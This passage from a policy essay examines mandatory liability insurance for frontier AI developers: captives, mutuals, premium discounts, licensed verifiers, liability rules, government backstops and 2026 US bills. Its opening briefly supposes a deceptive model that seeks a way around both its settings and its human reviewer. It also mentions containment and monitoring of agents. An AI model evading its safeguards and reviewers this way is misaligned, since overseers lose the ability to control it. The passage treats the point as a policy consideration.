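This argument is strong for ordinary business agents, and Munich Re's cover shows that at least part of it works in practice. It is weaker for frontier models. Unlike a pump, which does not try to get around its backup, a deceptive model might look for a way around both the settings and the reviewer, so their failures would be far from independent. Trout and his co-authors concede in the same opinion piece that good risk models for frontier systems do not yet exist.

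Insurers could check whether tests predict losses by recording the test scores of each customer's AI agent when they sell a policy and comparing them with later claims. If the worst-scoring tenth of agents produced a third of the claims, an insurer would have good grounds for charging those customers more, even without knowing why the test worked. Specialist insurers already collect both scores and claims. Frontier models have too few claims to compare, and most of the test records belong to the developers.

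## Requiring frontier developers to carry insurance

Frontier developers would probably buy too little liability insurance even if they could get as much as they wanted. Weil says the worst harms AI might cause far exceed what developers' assets would sell for if the companies closed. Even a large developer is therefore judgment-proof for those harms, like the small firm in the earlier example, and has little reason to pay for full coverage. Weil and Trout both propose that governments require developers to carry the insurance.

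### Rich developers and captives

A developer may neglect a catastrophic risk even if it could pay the damages. Trout points out that developers are racing for customers and that competitors can copy the results of expensive safety research. An AI disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island would hurt the whole industry's reputation, but the company that caused it would suffer only part of that harm. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

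A rich developer could technically meet an insurance requirement by using a captive, an insurer it owns. The developer avoids an outside insurer's mark-up and discloses less about its business, but no outsider judges its risk. Trout expects that Google and Microsoft would insure themselves this way if the law allowed it, so he would not let captives satisfy the requirement.

The rule against captives matters because Trout's preferred policy limit of about $2 billion is less than the richest developers could pay themselves. Anthropic is already paying a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. For a company as large as Google, the policy would add little to what victims could collect. It would mainly give an outsider a financial reason to examine the developer's models. It could also make the developer less careful, since the insurer would pay the $2 billion. A large deductible would reduce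 that moral hazard.

### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares two ways of writing the requirement.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, most of them small | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
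| Exclusions | Allowed | None for attacks with biological or similar weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's finances | No special standard | A high rating for financial strength |

Insurers would probably be willing to supply the cover required by the broad version of the mandate. Several would compete, but with so many small customers, Trout expects them mostly to wait for claims, as insurers often do in a new market. They would also exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. Businesses would at least know more clearly whether they were covered, because insurers would remove AI risks from ordinary policies and sell separate cover for them. Trout thinks this mandate would do little, if anything, to reduce harm.

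The narrow version resembles nuclear insurance, with large policies and a specialist insurer. It names the catastrophes because insurers have done much better with dangers they had thought of. Life insurers had included pandemics in their models before COVID-19 and came through it fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them, and they lost heavily. Trout suggests that the law could also make an AI insurer search regularly for new threats. That seems sensible, but an AI insurer would have nothing comparable to the records of past epidemics that life insurers had.

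### Finding $2 billion of cover

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He warns that insurers probably wouldn't supply much more than $500 million. If a law required $2 billion of cover and nobody would sell it, the law would in effect ban frontier AI, which Trout does not want.

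Weil is less worried about cost. He says the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium. That is reasonable if the premium is high because the developer is dangerous, but much less so if insurers refuse to cover any developer because they don't understand the risk.

Trout proposes letting developers form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. If they didn't, the government would make insurers set up a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers share a risk that none of them wants to cover alone. The association would charge more than a mutual, which should encourage developers to cooperate. A mutual could also borrow its members' engineers, who understand the technology better than insurers do.

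But a mutual with so few members would hardly spread the risk. If three developers each paid $120 million to $200 million a year, a single $2 billion claim would use up three to six years of their combined premiums. The early factory mutuals had a milder form of this problem, and their members promised to pay up to five times their premium in an emergency. The same promise from three AI developers would raise $1.8 billion to $3 billion, about enough to cover one such claim.

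With few members, each would have more reason to monitor the others. In the earlier example of 100 mills, an owner who installed sprinklers got back only a hundredth of what the sprinklers saved the mutual. In an AI mutual of three developers, each would bear about a third of the losses. But the members would also be competitors, and they could keep a newcomer out of the market by refusing it cover. The federal government once accused fire insurers of using a joint organization against their rivals in this way, so it would need to supervise an AI mutual's membership decisions.

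### What a safety discount could pay for

At a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. This is a rough guess, because Trout's rates are for smaller policies. Suppose the insurer gave a very safe developer a discount of 25 to 40 percent, the most that cyber and nuclear insurers seem to offer. The table shows how long a delay the discount would pay for if the developer held back a new model to make it safer.

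| | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly premium | $120 million | $200 million |
| Discount | 25 percent, or $30 million | 40 percent, or $80 million |
| Delay it pays for if the model would add $1 billion a year in revenue | 11 days | 29 days |
| Delay it pays for if the model would add $10 billion a year in revenue | 1 day | 3 days |

A discount of this size could make some costly precautions worthwhile. In the earlier example, an alignment method cost $20 million a year, and a developer with $300 million of cover would have saved only $1.2 million by adopting it. With $2 billion of cover at these higher rates, the discount would exceed that cost.

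But the discount is small compared with a large developer's budget. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in Congress, defines very large developers as those with gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the discount would be worth 0.6 to 1.6 percent of that revenue. It might pay for better security or monitoring, but it would rarely persuade a developer to hold back a valuable model for months, especially if customers might leave for a competitor in the meantime.

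The insurer's power to refuse cover would be much stronger. Under a mandate, a developer could not legally operate without a policy, so the insurer could insist on a precaution instead of just rewarding it. But an insurer would normally use this power only to prevent losses it would have to pay. The precaution in the earlier example would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save an insurer with a $2 billion limit only $1 million.

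### Insurers or independent verifiers

Many recent proposals rely instead on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that governments would license to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", Dean Ball argued for his own version, and the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into a model law.

Weil expects developers to choose lenient verifiers and doubts that licensing could prevent this. To catch a lenient verifier, the government would need staff who could check its technical judgments, and with such staff it would have less need for verifiers. If the government required insurance instead, officials would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. An insurer could hire the same experts as a verifier, but it would lose money if they were wrong.

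Car insurance shows that mandatory insurance can work when the victims are strangers. Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against harm to others, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

Weil also answers the worry that AI changes too fast to insure. A policy would cover a developer's whole business for a year instead of one model. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, released a model for anyone to download, or found abilities beyond those already tested. Routine updates would not require a new assessment.

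He is right that an insurer has more to lose than a paid verifier, but he may expect too much from competition among insurers. He argues that an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. With rare disasters, those losses could take decades to arrive, and until then the insurer would look successful. Cyber insurers competed partly by asking customers fewer questions. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not enough by itself. Trout's single specialist insurer would avoid much of the problem with competition.

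The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) has some protections against lenient verifiers. A verifier would have to certify that it had no conflicts of interest, report at least every six months, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. According to the summary, it would also have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. These rules would make leniency harder to hide, but the developer would still hire the verifier and could presumably replace it with a more agreeable one.

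### Whether the same precautions prevent catastrophes

Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, because the insurer could not pay for such a disaster either. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some direct public oversight. But like Trout and colleagues, he argues that much the same precautions prevent both insurable losses and catastrophes. His examples are better security against model theft, stronger containment during tests and use, and closer monitoring of agents. The break-in at Hugging Face followed from weakened safeguards and failed containment, and he thinks a much worse accident could begin the same way.

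This is plausible for containment and monitoring, but an insurer may not want enough of them. If stronger containment cost $10 million a year and prevented only $3 million of insured losses, the insurer would settle for a cheaper version, no matter how much uninsured harm the stronger version prevented.

A separate proposal by Weil would narrow this gap. After a near-miss, courts could award punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost, to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. If near-misses were 100 times as common as a $100 billion catastrophe, damages of $1 billion each would make the developer bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe while it could still pay. However, a court would have to estimate how close each incident had come to a catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

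### The case that AI insurers will repeat cyber insurers' failures

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability and insurance will make most AI systems safer. They make an exception for accidents such as driverless car crashes, which are public and frequent enough to tally. Failures of chatbots and agents are harder to observe. The law often does not require companies to report them, and if a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

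They also expect AI insurers to have the same trouble judging customers that cyber insurers had. Few insurers employ people who can examine an AI system, and experts agree on little beyond general ideas such as audits and red teaming. Insurers might therefore demand the wrong safeguards, or ones that are mostly for show.

Schwarcz and Wolff would start with reporting rules. A California law signed in September 2025, S.B. 53, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws based on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that causes more than $1 billion of damage, so its fines will not deter a large developer. Schwarcz and Wolff value the law for the data it should produce. They think the United States could have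 had mandatory reporting of cyberattacks twenty years earlier if regulators had not assumed that insurers and other companies would collect the information.

Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is strongest against a broad mandate, which would recreate much of the cyber insurance market. Under Trout's narrow mandate, a developer could not go without cover or switch to an insurer that asked fewer questions, and an insurer could justify employing a permanent team of engineers for a $2 billion policy. Under either mandate, insurers would still not know which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that regulators would have many of the same difficulties. Since better reports would also help insurers set prices, a government could sensibly require reporting first and insurance later.

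### Who is liable

A $2 billion liability policy pays the victim nothing if a court decides that the developer is not responsible for what its model did to a stranger. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) said that insurance probably would not work without liability. They would let developers and their customers divide most responsibility by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract with the developer.

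Several proposals would make developers' liability clearer:

- Rep. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would give AI companies a duty of care.
- The AI LEAD Act would allow claims for defective design and failure to warn, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.
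- A model bill for states, set out by Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which published it, says victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own.

Strict liability, which Trout prefers, would suit insurance best if the law also made one company responsible for each accident, as it does for nuclear power. The insurer would then know whose damages it had to cover. A duty of care would be harder to price, because a court would have to decide in each case what a careful developer should have done.

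A mandate would also give insurers a reason to lobby against further liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that courts tend to award more when the defendant is insured. He also cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence.

### Whether insurers would replace regulators

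Weil says an advantage of mandatory insurance is that officials would not need to judge which models are safe, but critics could reasonably see this as a weakness. If insurers did the inspecting, governments might never develop the expertise to regulate AI themselves, and they would still be responsible for any danger the insurers ignored.

Trout replies that private and public regulation can support each other. The threat of government action can keep private inspectors strict, and governments can turn an insurer's successful rule into law, as they did with airbags. The history of boilers partly supports this. American states gave insurers' inspectors official duties under state rules, but British inspection bodies helped to delay a public inspection law. The American arrangement suggests that a mandate should come with public standards and a duty to tell the government which developers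 insurers have refused to cover.

### Paying for losses above the limit

For losses too large for any private policy, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share when any of them causes a catastrophe. Under American nuclear law, the operators of all other reactors can similarly owe a payment after an accident at one. The government could provide a backstop for losses beyond that. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, it shares the cost of extreme terrorism losses, with a limit of $100 billion a year on total payments. Weil notes that Congress could choose a different limit for AI.

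Here is how such a system might divide a $30 billion loss. The amounts are invented.

| Source | Payment |
| --- | --- |
| Developer's deductible | $0.1 billion |
| Its insurance, up to $2 billion in all | $1.9 billion |
| Five frontier developers, $2 billion each | $10 billion |
| Government | $18 billion |

Each developer would have $2 billion at stake in how careful its competitors are, which might make it more willing to share safety research or report a rival's dangerous conduct. But a careful developer could fairly complain about paying for harm caused by a careless one.

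The government's share could cause moral hazard, because developers who got the promise for free would have no financial reason to worry about the last $18 billion. Trout would prefer a backstop that taxed developers according to the risk they pose. If the government had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of paying that $18 billion, it could charge $18 million a year and reduce the fee to $9 million for developers that halved the chance. By contrast, oil companies pay for a federal oil spill fund mainly through a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one.

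The chance is hard to estimate. Trout suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help the government set its fee, but says they need much more work. A backstop also wouldn't help in a disaster so severe that courts and governments could no longer function. Only prevention could help with such a disaster, which is one reason Weil wants direct public oversight of the most extreme risks.

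### The bills of December 2026

None of the main federal bills appears to require insurance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them and mentions no insurance requirement in any. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who checks developers | Other main features |
| --- | --- | --- |
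| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The detailed summary of that version lists audits, incident reports and penalties of up to $1 million a day, but no insurance requirement. Weil thinks an amendment could add one, since the bill already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight.

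The SAFE AI Act comes closer to meeting one requirement of an insurance mandate, because it would make developers liable to strangers. Its sponsors released the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement of the outline from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, mentions civil penalties and emergency powers but not insurance. Apart from the emergency powers, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

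Connecticut has gone furthest with IVOs. A law it enacted in spring 2026 creates a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. Weil mentions no insurance requirement in describing the law. A similar California bill, SB 813, failed, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

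Developers may soon choose their own auditors whatever Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also note that none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. A state might therefore be able to require insurance on its own, as states already do for drivers.

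### Whom a mandate would miss

Most American boiler explosions happened to owners who had never bought insurance, and a narrow AI mandate would also exclude many developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. If a mandate used the same threshold, a smaller company that trained a dangerous model with fewer operations would not need insurance. The bill's summary says officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but doesn't mention lowering them.

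An insurer would also lose much of its influence once a developer released a model for anyone to download. It could charge more before the release, but it could not monitor the people who ran or altered the model afterwards. A foreign developer that gave its model away might have no American business that a regulator could threaten to enforce the insurance requirement, and criminals who stole a model would not buy insurance.

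The narrow mandate would also exclude businesses that use AI. They would avoid the cost of catastrophe cover, but some accidents depend more on what a business lets an agent do than on the agent's underlying model. If a company gave an agent control of its payments and ignored the developer's warnings, the developer's insurer could do little about it. The broad mandate would apply to such companies, but insurers would inspect each one less.

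Some harms are hard to trace to any one company. Trout gives the example of American newsrooms that closed as business models and social media algorithms changed. Even if AI contributed to a loss like that, victims could not easily show which company had caused it, so no liability insurer would have to pay.
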